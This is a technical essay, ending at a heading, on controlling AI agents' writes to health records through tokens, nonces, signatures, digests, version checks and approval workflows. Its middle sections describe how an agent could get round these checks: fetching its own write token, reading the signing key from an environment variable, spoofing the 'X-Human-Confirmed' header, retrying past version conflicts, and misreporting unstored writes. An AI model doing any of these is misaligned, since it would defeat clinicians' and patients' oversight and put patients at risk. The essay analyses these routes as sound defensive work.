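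If two copies of the same request arrive together, the server may look up the nonce for both before recording it, and so accept both. To prevent this, the server has to look up and record the nonce in one indivisible operation. A hospital that runs several copies of the server needs one nonce store that they all share.

A nonce prevents replay only if the server records that it has been used. A comment in the docs.rs code describes the request ID as protection against replay, but the verification function checks only the expiry time and the signature, and nothing in that file records used IDs. Unless another part of the software records them, the token can be reused until it expires.

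Single use also prevents duplicate readings when a connection drops. If the server stored the reading but its reply was lost, a repeated request fails at step 6. However, the agent then receives an error for a write that succeeded. A server can avoid this by saving the result with the nonce and returning it when the request is repeated. A different failure occurs if the server marks the nonce as used but then fails to store the reading. A record server can prevent this by putting both steps in one database transaction, so that they succeed or fail together. A proxy in front of somebody else's record server usually cannot, so the nurse may have to approve the reading again.

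Since a single-use token needs a database anyway, a hospital could leave out the signature and store the approval in the database. WorkOS's tutorial does this. The agent receives only an identifier, and the server marks the matching approval as used if the user, tool, arguments, status and expiry time all agree. A signature is more useful when the issuer and the record server are separate systems with no shared approval database. It also lets the server reject forged tokens without a look-up.

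### Shared keys, public keys and stolen tokens

Where several systems check write tokens, a public-key signature is safer than an HMAC, because a break-in at one of those systems does not expose the signing key. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes how the LiteLLM gateway signs a token for a tool call with its private key and publishes the matching public key for MCP servers. The open-source package *valiss* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) builds one public key into each server, so the server can verify credentials offline.

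A write token is normally a bearer token, so with either kind of code a stolen copy works until someone uses the token or it expires.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) ties a token to a key that the client holds. It works in four steps:

1. The client generates a pair of keys and proves to the authorisation server that it holds the private one.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token.
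3. With each request, the client sends a short message, called a proof, signed with the private key. The proof contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The record server checks the proof's signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who copies only the token cannot produce a valid proof. Curity's *From the HEART*, about a set of OAuth rules for health care, recommends techniques like this to protect against stolen tokens. Keys with different purposes should stay separate. Jack Henry, which makes banking software, tells developers to use the app's registered key, not the key for DPoP proofs, to sign the message that identifies their app.

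DPoP offers little protection against the agent itself. The agent's program holds the private key and signs every request the model's tool calls produce, so a write caused by a misunderstanding or a planted instruction still has a valid proof. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the blood pressure reading.

*SURADAR* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, does cover the body. The client and server share a secret seed S and derive a new key for each request:

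ctx = SHA-256(method ‖ 0 ‖ path ‖ 0 ‖ organisation ‖ 0 ‖ scope)

K₁ = HMAC-SHA256(S, T ‖ ctx)

K = HMAC-SHA256(K₁, R)

sig = HMAC-SHA256(K, body)

T is the number of the current 30-second interval, and the server also accepts adjacent intervals to allow for clock differences. R is a nonce of 16 random bytes. The zeros are null bytes, which separate the fields without the ambiguity of vertical bars. Changing the method, the path or a single digit of the reading invalidates the signature. But the client holds S and can sign any request, so the signature shows which program sent the write and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that a person wanted it.

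### HealthClaw Guardrails and its token

HealthClaw Guardrails is an open-source proxy, a program that sits between an agent and a FHIR server and forwards the requests it accepts. It requires a write token, which it calls a step-up token. HealthClaw's *Wiki* describes the token as follows:

- The proxy signs it with HMAC-SHA256.
- It contains a random 128-bit nonce.
- It expires after five minutes.
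- It works for only one tenant. A tenant is a group of records that the proxy keeps apart from all others, such as those of one customer.

An agent can read a record just by naming its tenant in a header, but it must also send the token to change one. Health Samurai's *We standardized how to get health data* demonstrates this with a blood pressure reading. The agent's first attempt to write it, without a token, fails with error 401. Requests with a token still fail, with error 428, until one includes confirmation from a person.

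The wiki does not mention tying the token to a patient, an operation or the content of a change. It may be out of date, since it lists 12 tools and Health Samurai's post mentions 29, but the post does not mention this either. If the token contains only what the wiki lists, a token obtained to write one patient's blood pressure would also permit removing another patient's allergy in the same tenant. The wiki also does not describe a store of spent nonces. Without one, the token could be reused for five minutes.

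The protection that tenant binding provides depends on who the tenant is. HealthClaw aims to give patients control over agents that use their records. If each patient has a separate tenant, the binding restricts the token nearly as much as a patient field would. If a whole hospital is one tenant, the token covers every chart in the hospital.

The binding is weaker still when the proxy forwards writes to a separate record server. According to HealthClaw's *FHIR Upstream Server Proxy*, only the proxy keeps tenants apart. The proxy also does not pass on a user's SMART permissions. If it connects to the record server with one account for everyone, as in Health Samurai's example, that account's permissions limit which charts an agent can change.

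Health Samurai concedes in its post that a separate credential does not by itself stop a determined attacker, but argues that it makes writes "a distinct, auditable event class" rather than a side effect of a conversation. Writes do become distinct in a narrow sense, because an agent that doesn't present a token cannot write, and its attempt looks different from a read. But the proxy could already recognise a write from the HTTP method.

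The token also adds little to the audit trail. HealthClaw logs every read and write, with or without a token. The wiki's list of logged details includes the event type, resource, tenant, agent, outcome and time, but no token identifier, so an auditor would struggle to match a write to the token that allowed it.

Whether a write can still be a side effect depends on how the agent gets the token. Under the wiki's instructions, a client gets one by sending a GET request to an address on the proxy, and the only requirement named is the tenant header. A program could send that request automatically whenever the model tries to write. In the example of the brother's penicillin allergy, the program would receive error 401, fetch a token and try again, without the patient having asked for anything. The instructions therefore do not support the claim in HealthClaw's *Frequently Asked Questions* that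 the token guarantees "explicit human intent behind the token issuance". HealthClaw also requires confirmation for allergies, but this is a separate control with its own weaknesses.

An agent might fetch the token itself. In HealthClaw's set-up guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent checks the status of an import with `curl`, a command that sends web requests. The agent could use the same command to request a write token from the same proxy, unless the operator has blocked that address. The guide also tells users to put the signing key in an environment variable, a setting inherited by programs started from the same terminal window. If a user starts the agent from that window, it can read the key and sign its own tokens.

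These accounts all come from people close to the project. Eugene Vestel, who wrote the Health Samurai post, founded HealthClaw.io, according to Health Samurai's *Eugene Vestel*. Health Samurai sells the record server used in the post's example. No independent evaluation seems to be available. The project's own test program gave the proxy its grade of A, with seven out of seven properties passed. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) only summarises a talk in which Vestel presented the project.

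The project publishes its code and some of its faults. In one, a failure to write the audit entry cancelled the requested change, but the proxy still reported success. An agent would then have told its user that the chart was up to date when it was not.

### How many unwanted writes a token permits

An agent can write far faster than a person can notice the changes. Suppose it makes ten write calls a minute because it is stuck in a loop or following an instruction planted in a document. With a reusable credential, the maximum number of unwanted writes is this rate multiplied by the credential's lifetime. Access tokens commonly last an hour, which is the default in FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, and the lifetime in WorkOS's example. In that hour, the agent could make up to 600 unwanted writes.

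| Write credential | Unwanted writes with one credential | Unwanted writes in an hour if the agent can renew it freely |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for an hour, reusable | 10 × 60 = 600 | 600 |
| Valid for five minutes, reusable | 10 × 5 = 50 | 600 |
| Single-use | 1 | 600 |

Allowing 30 seconds for clock differences would raise the figure from 50 to 55. If HealthClaw's tokens are reusable, as its documentation suggests, they belong in the middle row.

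The middle column applies to a thief who has copied one token, and to an agent that cannot get another without help. The last column applies to an agent whose tools can fetch a new token on demand, so its total stays at 600 even with shorter lifetimes and single use. Limiting how many tokens the issuer grants per hour, or requiring a person to approve each one, would lower that total.

These are upper limits and do not predict how often an agent will make mistakes. Many unwanted writes take only one call. An agent that records the brother's penicillin allergy two seconds after it obtains a token has used the token once, before it expired, for the right patient and a permitted operation. Expiry limits how long an approval remains usable, but does not prevent a wrong entry made within that time.

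### Who may issue a token

A write token can show that somebody wanted a change only if the issuer learned this from a source other than the agent. For example, the issuer could wait until a person has completed a sign-in check before issuing the token. BlockAuth's *Step-Up Authentication* describes a signed receipt that a service issues when a user has entered a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The receipt covers a class of operations, such as withdrawals, so it proves that the user was present but not which withdrawal the user wanted.

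Kite's *Passkey security overhaul* (2026) describes a stricter version for actions such as sending money from a wallet. The user approves with a passkey, a private key that stays on a device and that the user unlocks, for example with a fingerprint. The process has four steps:

1. The server creates an HMAC token that commits to the type of action, its target and a hash of its parameters.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of this token and sends the result to the user's device as a challenge.
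3. The user unlocks the passkey, and the device signs the challenge.
4. The server checks the signature and a stored record of the session, which prevents a second use.

The device's signature covers one action with one set of parameters. The agent cannot produce this signature because it does not have the passkey. A hospital could use the same method for a prescription, but the user would still depend on the screen to show the prescription correctly. *OASNT* (2026), another proposal in the format of an internet standard, addresses this problem with separate digests of the action and of the text that the person read.

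The agent must also be unable to bypass the issuer. In Kite's software, an operator can turn off the check for each type of action in a configuration setting, which is useful after a faulty update. An agent that could edit that setting, or obtain the record server's own credentials, would not need a token. PyMedplum's *MCP Server*, the documentation of a tool server for Medplum records, warns that if such a server holds valid credentials, anyone who can reach it over a network effectively has administrator access.

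A signing key needs protection for as long as it is in use. Under HealthClaw's set-up instructions, the whole proxy uses a single key of 32 random bytes, so anyone who obtained it could forge tokens for every tenant. The US standards agency NIST has drafted recommended lifetimes for signing keys that take into account whether a key serves more than one tenant.

### OAuth's step-up challenge

OAuth has its own way to ask whether a person is still there, the Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol (RFC 9470). Suppose a clinician connected an agent at 8:00, and at 11:00 the agent tries to change a prescription. The record server can reply with error 401 and this header:

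```
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication", max_age="300"
```

The client should then send the clinician back to the sign-in page. She signs in again, and the client receives a new access token that records the time. The server checks that the sign-in happened no more than 300 seconds ago. It can also require a stronger form of sign-in. Attesto, a software library that implements the standard, reads both the time and the strength of the sign-in from the token.

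MCP's similarly named Step-Up Authorization Flow deals instead with missing scopes. The server replies with error 403, and the client requests a token with wider permissions. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) warns against confusing the two procedures. An agent that responds to a demand for a fresh sign-in by requesting more scopes has increased its own access because nobody was watching. HealthClaw's step-up token follows neither procedure, despite its name.

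According to WorkOS, MCP's authorisation rules do not include RFC 9470, and few MCP clients can handle the challenge it defines. A client that does not recognise the challenge passes it to the model as an ordinary error, and the model may try another tool. WorkOS sells an alternative, but also admits that its own sign-in service has no documented `max_age` setting at the address MCP clients use.

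Even with full support, the challenge shows only that the clinician signed in recently, not which change she wanted. A write token for a single change is narrower, and the issuer can ask for a fresh sign-in before granting one.

### Tasks that outlast the token

A five-minute token lasts long enough for a nurse at a bedside but not for an agent that works overnight. An agent that compares medication logs with allergy lists might find 30 labels to question by 3 a.m., but the pharmacist doesn't arrive until 8. If the agent obtained a token when it found each label, all 30 tokens would expire before the pharmacist arrived.

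A longer lifetime or automatic renewal would bring back the exposure that the token was meant to reduce. It is safer to let the request wait and issue the token only when the pharmacist approves the change. WorkOS's sample code instead starts a five-minute limit when the agent asks for approval, so the user has to notice the request, sign in, decide and return to the agent within that time. A clinician who is with a patient would often miss the deadline. A hospital could keep the request open until the end of the next shift and, once the clinician approves it, issue a token that lasts a minute or two.

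Thirty single-use tokens also require 30 approvals. The issuer could put all 30 changes in one token, but the pharmacist may then approve them all after reading only the first few. Requests that wait for hours are also risky, because another clinician may have changed the allergy list in the meantime.

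## Proposing, confirming and committing a change

A record server can handle a write in two stages, proposal and commit. The agent first proposes a change, and the server previews it without altering the chart. A person can then read the preview and approve or reject the change before the server commits it to the chart. This approval guards against unintended changes only if the agent cannot supply it and the server stores the same entry that the person read.

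### One blood pressure from proposal to storage

A patient tells her clinic's agent, "My blood pressure was 142 over 88 at 9:20. Please record it." She has asked for the change, so this is not a side-effect write, but the agent could still record the wrong numbers. If the clinic uses HealthClaw, the proxy that requires a write token, the request passes through these stages:

| The agent's request | The proxy's reply | Effect on the chart |
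|---|---|---|
| `fhir_propose_write`, with the reading as an Observation | A preview, marked as needing a person's confirmation | None |
| `fhir_commit_write` without a write token | Error 401 | None |
| `fhir_commit_write` with a token | Error 428 | None |
| `fhir_commit_write` with a token and a confirmation | Success | The record server stores the reading |

The agent's program can fetch the token by itself, so confirmation is the only stage meant to involve a person. Health Samurai's demonstration ends by querying the record server directly, rather than through the proxy, to verify that the reading arrived. This is a sensible precaution, since the proxy once reported success for changes it had cancelled.

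According to HealthClaw's demonstration page *MCP Guardrail Patterns for Healthcare AI*, the proxy checks for required fields and applies some limits on values at the proposal stage, but does not check whether a code comes from the right vocabulary. An Observation without a status would fail, but one with a valid code for the wrong test would probably pass.

HealthClaw's documentation does not describe anything that links a commit to an earlier proposal, such as an identifier or a digest. Without such a link, an agent could preview 142 over 88 and then commit 124 over 88.

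### A confirmation that the agent can supply

The confirmation in the last row of the table is a web header, `X-Human-Confirmed: true`. Any program that can reach the proxy can add it, as the wiki acknowledges, and HealthClaw's FAQ advises users to treat the header as a "pattern demonstration". The FAQ also claims that an agent cannot bypass the check on its own, but that is true only if the header comes from software that the agent does not control. If the program around the model adds the header to every commit, or if the agent can send its own web requests, the proxy will store changes that no person has seen.

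HealthClaw's developers used to rely on the same header for real-world actions, such as phone calls, text messages and submitted forms. They stopped because, as Health Samurai explains, "a header is spoofable by the caller that sets it." Now, when an agent commits one of these actions, the proxy only replies with code 202, which means the action awaits confirmation. A person approves the action through a separate path. Carrying it out uses up a one-time credential, which the proxy claims in one indivisible step.

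Clinical writes still depend on the header, so a text message to a patient has stronger protection than a new prescription for her. The developers reserve the separate, stricter path for irreversible actions, such as sending a text message. A clinician can correct a chart, but a pharmacy may dispense a wrong prescription before anyone corrects it, and a false allergy entry can influence treatment for years. A clinic would do better to use the stricter path for both messages and clinical writes.

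### Tying the approval to the exact entry

Suppose the agent swaps two digits in the proposed Observation, writing 124 over 88, but tells the patient in the chat, "I'll record 142 over 88. Is that right?" She says yes. The wrong reading is plausible, so format and range checks would not stop it. Only the patient could notice the mistake, and she would need to see the entry itself.

The server should therefore generate the preview. Ordinary code can turn the proposed resource into a readable line and send it to the patient's app or to an approval page, without passing it through the model. HL7's *Digital Signatures*, part of a working draft of the next FHIR version, describes a similar problem with signatures. People sign some representation of a resource rather than the resource itself, and the two can differ.

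A payload digest ties the approval to the entry:

1. The agent sends its proposal.
2. The server validates the proposal, renders it for the patient and computes a digest d of the exact change.
3. The patient approves what she sees, and the issuer puts d in a write token.
4. The agent sends the commit with the token.
5. The server recomputes the digest from the request it is about to carry out and refuses the request if the result differs from d.

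The digest should cover more than the reading:

d = SHA-256(method ‖ 0 ‖ address ‖ 0 ‖ version ‖ 0 ‖ content)

The method and address prevent the agent from using an approved addition to update another entry. The version applies to changes to existing entries and is empty for new ones. The zeros are null bytes that separate the parts.

If the same server handles the proposal and the commit, it is often simpler to keep the proposed resource in the server's database and let the agent commit it by identifier alone. The agent then cannot alter the content, so the server does not need to compare versions. The server could also store the reading as soon as the patient approves it, and the agent would then only make the proposal. A digest is more useful when one system collects approvals and another holds the record, or when an auditor later needs proof of what the patient approved.

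### Reformatted text and fields the server adds

A digest changes completely if a single byte of the input changes, but the same FHIR entry can have many byte sequences. These two fragments mean the same thing and have different digests:

```json
{"value":142,"unit":"mmHg"}
{ "unit": "mmHg", "value": 142 }
```

Programs often reorder fields or change spacing when they rewrite a resource, and HL7 does not require FHIR servers to preserve spacing in JSON, so both sides need to convert the entry to one standard form before they hash it. For signed FHIR resources in JSON, HL7 requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one way. The scheme keeps lists in their original order, so a program that moves the diastolic component before the systolic one still changes the digest.

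When the server creates an entry, it ignores any identifier, version number or update time in the request and fills in its own values, so the stored reading always differs from the one the patient approved. The difference causes no problem if the server checks the digest on the incoming request before adding these values, but it matters if somebody later wants to verify the stored entry against the approval.

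HL7 offers two solutions in its R6 ballot text. One is to sign the entry after the server has stored it. The signature can later show that nobody has altered the entry, but an approval has to come before the entry is stored. The other is to leave the changing fields out of the calculation. HL7's *Da Vinci Clinical Data Exchange (CDex)*, a guide for sharing patient data, excludes the identifier and metadata of a signed bundle. HL7's *Canonical Resource Management Infrastructure Implementation Guide* also excludes the narrative, the text in a FHIR resource for human readers.

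Anyone can alter an excluded field without invalidating the approval. An agent could send the approved numbers with a narrative that gives different ones, and a clinician might read only the narrative. A clinic that excludes the narrative should have the server write it. Metadata can include security tags, which HL7 advises protecting by other means when a signature does not cover them.

References between entries can also allow unintended changes. A prescription may point to a separate Medication resource instead of containing the drug's details. If someone changes that resource from a 5 mg tablet to a 50 mg tablet after a doctor approves the prescription, the prescription and its digest stay the same. The server can prevent this by copying the drug's details into the prescription before it shows the preview.

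### A chart that changes before the commit

Suppose that at 3 a.m. an agent proposes marking a patient's penicillin allergy as refuted because she has since taken amoxicillin without trouble. At 7:30 an allergist adds details of a new reaction to the same entry. At 8:00 a pharmacist approves the agent's proposal from a preview that still shows the old entry. If the server carries out the change, it overwrites the allergist's update.

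FHIR can prevent this with a version check. The server gives every version of an entry a label, and an update can state which version it applies to:

```
PUT AllergyIntolerance/pen-12
If-Match: W/"4"
```

The allergist's edit created version 5, so the server replies with error 412 and leaves the entry unchanged. The agent has to make a new proposal, and the pharmacist sees the new reaction.

Servers do not have to support this check. HL7 made version tracking optional because many existing record systems lack it and their owners could not easily add it. Where a server tracks versions, the hospital can make the check compulsory. England's national record service does this by rejecting any update without an `If-Match` header, according to the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*.

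The problem predates AI agents. CDS Hooks is a standard that lets decision-support software suggest record changes to clinicians. In *docs / Issue #452*, dennispatterson (2018), a contributor to the standard, pointed out that another clinician might change an entry before anyone accepted a suggested update to it, and that the suggestion carried no equivalent of `If-Match`.

An agent trying to complete its task may respond to error 412 by fetching version 5 and sending the same change again with the new label. The server will accept it, which defeats the check. The pharmacist's approval must therefore apply only to version 4, which is why the digest above includes the version.

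Error codes can mislead an agent too. In the HTTP standards, code 428 means that the server requires a conditional request, for instance one with `If-Match`. HealthClaw uses it for a missing confirmation, so a program written for the standard meaning might add a version label and try again instead of asking a person to confirm. The NHS service uses 412 for a missing header and 409 for an outdated version, whereas FHIR uses 400 and 412 for the same errors. Because these meanings vary, a clinic should not rely on the model to infer them.

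A version check protects only the entry that the agent wants to change. Suppose an agent proposes a potassium replacement because the latest potassium result was low, and a normal result arrives before the doctor approves the order. The order is a new entry, so the server has no earlier version to check. The server would need to check the laboratory results again when it commits the order, or the proposal could list the results the agent used so that the server can look for newer ones.

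HealthClaw's redaction creates a different risk for updates, because the proxy shortens a patient's name to initials and masks identifiers before an agent reads them. If the agent then corrects one field of the Patient resource and sends the whole resource back, the initials could replace the real name. The version check would pass because the agent had read the latest version. HL7 warns that a partial copy of a resource is not a suitable basis for an update but lets each server decide whether to accept such an update. HealthClaw tags redacted copies, but its documentation does not describe a rule that rejects them as updates. Updating only the changed field with PATCH would avoid the problem.

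### Repeated requests

An idempotency key lets the agent safely retry a commit after a dropped connection. The client sends this identifier with the original request and each retry, and the server returns the first result instead of storing a duplicate reading.

*MCP for FHIR*, a white paper from Fire Arrow, which sells a FHIR server, recommends an idempotency key for every tool that writes. No finished standard yet defines a common HTTP header for these keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes one to make POST and PATCH requests fault-tolerant, but it is still a working-group draft.

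The key must stay the same across attempts. Cloudflare tells developers who use its agent software to build the key from a stable identifier, such as an invoice number, and never from a timestamp or a random value. A blood pressure reading has no comparable identifier, and a key built from the call's contents would change if the model rewrote the call and gave the time as 9:21. The proposal's identifier solves both problems because the server creates it once, before the first attempt to commit.

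It does not help when an agent loses track of the conversation and proposes the same reading again. The second proposal has a new identifier, and the patient may approve it without remembering the first. The server can look for a matching entry with FHIR's conditional create:

```
POST Observation
If-None-Exist: patient=2087&code=85354-9&date=2026-11-03T09:20:00-05:00
```

If the server finds one match, it stores nothing and replies much as it would after storing a new record, but with code 200 instead of 201. If it finds several, it returns error 412. HL7 still classes this feature as for trial use, and not every server supports it.

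The search terms must be specific enough to tell separate readings apart. If the clinic searched by date without the time, the patient's evening reading would match her morning one. The server would discard the evening reading, and an agent that did not distinguish a 200 response from a 201 would tell her that it had recorded the reading.

### Signing what the person read

*OASNT* is a proposed format for proving which change a person approved. Arun Thallapelly of OmniArx wrote it and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it carries no endorsement. The current version expires in February 2027. Thallapelly argues that an approval is often just a flag in a database, so investigators cannot later tell what the approver saw.

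Under his proposal, an app on the person's device displays the action and asks for approval. A key in the device's secure hardware then signs a token with two digests. The first covers the action. For the blood pressure, the app would hash this text:

```
record_blood_pressure|diastolic=88&measured=2026-11-03T09:20:00-05:00&patient=Patient/2087&systolic=142
```

The second covers the disclosure, meaning the text on the screen:

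```
record_blood_pressure
diastolic: 88
measured: 2026-11-03T09:20:00-05:00
patient: Patient/2087
systolic: 142
```

Before storing the reading, the server builds the action and disclosure texts from its own copy of the request, hashes them and refuses the token if either digest differs from the one in the token. If a faulty app displayed one reading and signed another, the digest of the action would match the request but the digest of the disclosure would not, so the server would catch the fault. The token may also include a fingerprint of the web request, and the app should set the token to expire within two minutes.

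The display rules suit machines better than patients. They build the text entirely from the action's name and its parameters, in alphabetical order, without explanation. This stops anyone from adding a misleading description, but `Patient/2087` will mean nothing to most patients. A clinic could add the patient's name and the word "mmHg" as parameters, but the text would be longer and not much easier to understand.

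Thallapelly acknowledges that a valid token shows that the device's key signed a digest of certain text, but not that anyone read or understood the text. A thoroughly compromised phone could display text other than what it signed. The token records whether the phone's software appeared intact, but the phone makes that assessment itself. The token also does not show that the facts are still correct. A doctor's approval of the potassium order would remain valid after the normal result arrived, so the server still has to repeat its clinical checks.

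A companion draft, *OASNT-ENFORCE* (Thallapelly, 2026), describes a proxy that enforces the approval. The proxy refuses every request without a token and fingerprints the request it will forward, regardless of what the agent claims to be sending. It can check the fingerprint and the signature, but a general-purpose proxy cannot turn a FHIR request back into the text that the person read, so it has to accept the digests of the action and the disclosure without checking them. To check these as well, the hospital needs software that understands the record.

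The companion draft also covers approvals with alternatives. A doctor might approve a referral to one clinic, or to a second clinic if the first is full. The doctor's device signs a token for each referral, and because both tokens are valid, an agent could send both referrals. Thallapelly gives the tokens a shared group value, and the proxy accepts only one token from each group. As with nonces, a hospital's proxies must share one list of used groups. Otherwise, two proxies may each accept a referral without reporting an error.

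Other drafts compete with this one. *Human-Authorization Binding* (Schrock, 2026) argues that many formats for recording agents' actions reserve a place for human approval without defining what belongs in it, and offers a single definition. In *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a signed approval is only evidence, and the system that receives it decides whether to allow the action. None of these formats is an agreed standard, so a hospital that adopted one now might have to replace it.

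Banks already apply the same principle to payments. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a European Union rule that Thallapelly cites, ties the authentication code for an online payment to the payment's amount and payee. A code for a payment of €100 to one account does not authorise a payment of €1,000 or a payment to a different account.

The comparison between payments and health records is helpful but limited. A payer knows the two most important details of a payment, but a patient who sees a prescription's drug, dose, route, frequency and duration may not know whether the dose is right. A code tied to the details stops anyone from changing them after approval, but someone qualified still has to judge them beforehand.

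### Every clinical write, or only the risky ones

Developers disagree about how many writes a person should confirm. Health Samurai wants a server to hold every clinical write for confirmation. Fire Arrow similarly recommends human review for high-risk calls, which it says include writes. OpenAI's tools for building agents leave more to the developer. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a run can pause so that "a person or policy" can approve a sensitive action, and the policy can be an automatic rule.

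If every write needs confirmation, nobody has to predict which ones are dangerous, which is hard to do, as HealthClaw's list shows. Its wiki lists ten types of entry that need confirmation, including observations, allergies and prescriptions. The list omits ServiceRequest, which covers referrals and test orders, and DocumentReference, which covers clinical notes, although the proxy supports both, so by the wiki's account a referral for surgery doesn't need a person's confirmation even though a home blood pressure reading does.

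One objection to requiring approval for every change is that people stop reading requests that are nearly always correct. Suppose 500 patients at a clinic each record their blood pressure twice a day, and a nurse has to approve every reading. At ten seconds each, the 1,000 approvals would take nearly three hours a day. If 1% of the readings were wrong, the nurse would approve 99 correct readings for every one she should reject.

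Hospitals already have this problem with allergy warnings, which the doctors in Pratt's study often had good reason to ignore. Unlike an ignored alert, an ignored approval request does no harm, because the server stores nothing until someone presses the button. But someone can still approve a harmful change out of habit.

Habituation to confirmation prompts depends on who confirms. A patient who approves her own two readings a day has few prompts to answer, and she knows the right numbers better than the nurse does. The nurse's time is better spent on readings that need a clinical decision.

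A clinic could therefore keep an explicit approval for every write and vary who gives it:

| Proposed change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Home blood pressure in the patient's usual range | The patient |
| Home blood pressure far outside that range | The patient, with an immediate alert to the clinic |
| New allergy reported by the patient | The patient first, then a clinician, with a pending entry visible to prescribers in the meantime |
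| Removal of an allergy, or a new or altered prescription | A clinician with authority to make that change |

The server has to assign these tiers based on the proposed entry and the current chart. If an agent labeled its own proposals, it would sometimes label a risky one as routine, either by mistake or because of an instruction planted in a document.

Tiers based on unusual values also miss errors that produce ordinary values. If the agent recorded a blood pressure of 142 over 88 as 412 over 88, the error would attract attention, but 124 over 88 looks normal and would receive the lightest check. One such error does little harm, but repeated errors could cause the clinic to overlook high blood pressure, so somebody should still compare a sample of stored readings with the patient's monitor.

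### Making each confirmation easier to check

Narrow tools reduce how much a person has to verify. Fire Arrow suggests giving an agent a tool called `record_blood_pressure`, which takes a patient identifier and two numbers, instead of one that can create any FHIR entry. Ordinary code then adds the LOINC code, the unit and the status, and can reject a systolic pressure of 412. The preview becomes one short line, and the agent cannot use the tool to record an allergy.

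The suggested tool could be narrowed further by removing the patient identifier from its inputs. The server can get the identifier from the patient's sign-in, so the agent would have no chance to supply a wrong one. The tool also lacks a field for the time of measurement, so if a patient reports a morning reading in the evening, the server might store it with the wrong time.

Fire Arrow says its advice comes from systems in live use but publishes no figures. MedAgentBench v2, whose tools build the web requests for the agent, gives the advice some support. This approach is less flexible, because a clinic has to write and maintain a tool for each kind of change it wants to allow, and an agent will have to refuse requests that nobody anticipated.

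Itemised confirmation helps when a single task produces several changes. CareAgents, the consumer app built on HealthClaw, uses it for the medications and allergies on a new doctor's intake form. According to Health Samurai, the server rebuilds the list of items when the patient submits the form, so a manipulated request cannot leave one out. A patient with 12 medications and three allergies makes 15 decisions, which is tolerable before a first appointment but would be too many every week.

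Batching approvals reduces interruptions. The patient with the home monitor could approve a week's 14 readings in one table. This might improve accuracy, because 241 over 88 stands out in a column of values near 140. However, the readings would reach the clinic late, so the server would have to send unusual ones for approval immediately.

Batch approval works best when the items are alike and a mistake in any one of them is easy to see. An overnight agent's 30 proposals to remove penicillin labels might look identical in a table, but each depends on a different patient's history, and the pharmacist has to open the medication log to judge it. The server should therefore require separate approval for each removal and show the evidence beside it, even if the pharmacist then gets through only ten in a morning.

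## How hospitals control writes by people

Hospitals had separate steps for entering a change and putting it into effect long before they had AI agents. A nurse can type an order that takes effect only when a doctor signs it, and a pharmacist can hold a prescription that looks wrong. An agent can work within many of these controls, but hospitals designed them for people, who work more slowly than software and can lose their licences. Some of the controls are weaker when software takes a person's place.

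### Roles and accounts

A record system gives each account a role, such as ward nurse, pharmacist or billing clerk, and attaches permissions to the role. A ward nurse can usually record blood pressures and the doses she gives. A clerk can book appointments without opening clinical notes. When someone changes jobs, an administrator gives their account a new role instead of editing individual permissions.

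An agent should have its own account, with a narrower role than the person it works for. SMART scopes limit what the agent's token can do at the FHIR interface. The role limits what the account can do, so it still applies when a computer-use agent works through the EHR's screens.

Separate accounts also let a hospital enforce separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both enter and approve the same change, which finance departments use for payments. If an agent signs in as the clinician, the server receives the entry and the approval from one account and has no way to check whether the agent or the clinician pressed "sign".

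Hospitals often make roles broad because they trust their staff's judgement. A nurse may be able to edit the allergy list of every patient on her ward, and the hospital relies on her to do so only when she has a reason. An agent with the same role might edit a list because of a sentence in a referral letter, so its role needs to leave much less to judgement.

### Orders that wait for a signature

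In many clinics, a nurse or medical assistant fills in the drug, dose and quantity for a prescription renewal and leaves the draft in the doctor's queue. The doctor can sign, edit or reject it, and the pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor signs. Hospitals call such an order pended or held.

An agent can do the assistant's part with little change to the workflow, and Epic's charting tool already queues orders this way. The main danger is that nobody signs the draft. If the agent tells a patient on Friday that it has "sent the refill" but the order waits unsigned until Tuesday, the patient may run out of tablets. The agent should report the status the server returns, and each queue needs an owner and a deadline.

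A human assistant can also tell the doctor things that the order does not contain, such as that the patient sounded short of breath on the phone. An agent's draft contains only what the agent recorded, so a doctor who is used to relying on an assistant may wrongly assume that a tidy draft is complete.

Some signed orders take effect only when someone activates them. A surgeon may sign postoperative orders before an operation, and a nurse activates them when the patient reaches the ward. The nurse can decline to activate them if the operation did not go as planned. A hospital should therefore treat permission to activate a signed order as permission to write, and not give it to an agent merely because a doctor has signed the order.

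### Cosignature for trainees

In American teaching hospitals, a medical student's order usually has no effect until a doctor signs it. A resident, a qualified doctor still in training, can usually sign orders that take effect at once, and a supervising doctor reviews the work later. This later review can find an error and perhaps limit the harm, but only review before an order takes effect can prevent it.

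Supervisors give trainees more independence as they demonstrate competence. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, includes a similar approach for AI, a state-monitored "digital residency," among its long-term licensing ideas.

Comparing agents to residents has a serious weakness, because a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, while a resident is the same doctor from one day to the next. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at first, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. An agent can also repeat one misunderstanding with hundreds of patients before a supervisor reviews the first case, but a resident would repeat it with only a few.

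### Read-back of verbal orders

Doctors sometimes give orders aloud, for instance during a resuscitation or over the phone at night. The nurse writes the order down and reads it back, and the doctor confirms or corrects it. Staff often say the digits separately, "one five" for 15, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike. The doctor must later sign the order in the record. Medicare's rules require hospitals to use verbal orders infrequently.

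Reading numbers back digit by digit would also suit voice agents, which can mishear them too. But a nurse reads from the order she has just written, while an agent's spoken summary may differ from its tool call, so the agent should read out the server's preview instead.

Read-back also depends on the doctor listening. A doctor who has just said "15 milligrams" will probably notice if she hears "50" within seconds, but she is less likely to notice it in a queue of drafts six hours later.

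### Signatures for controlled substances

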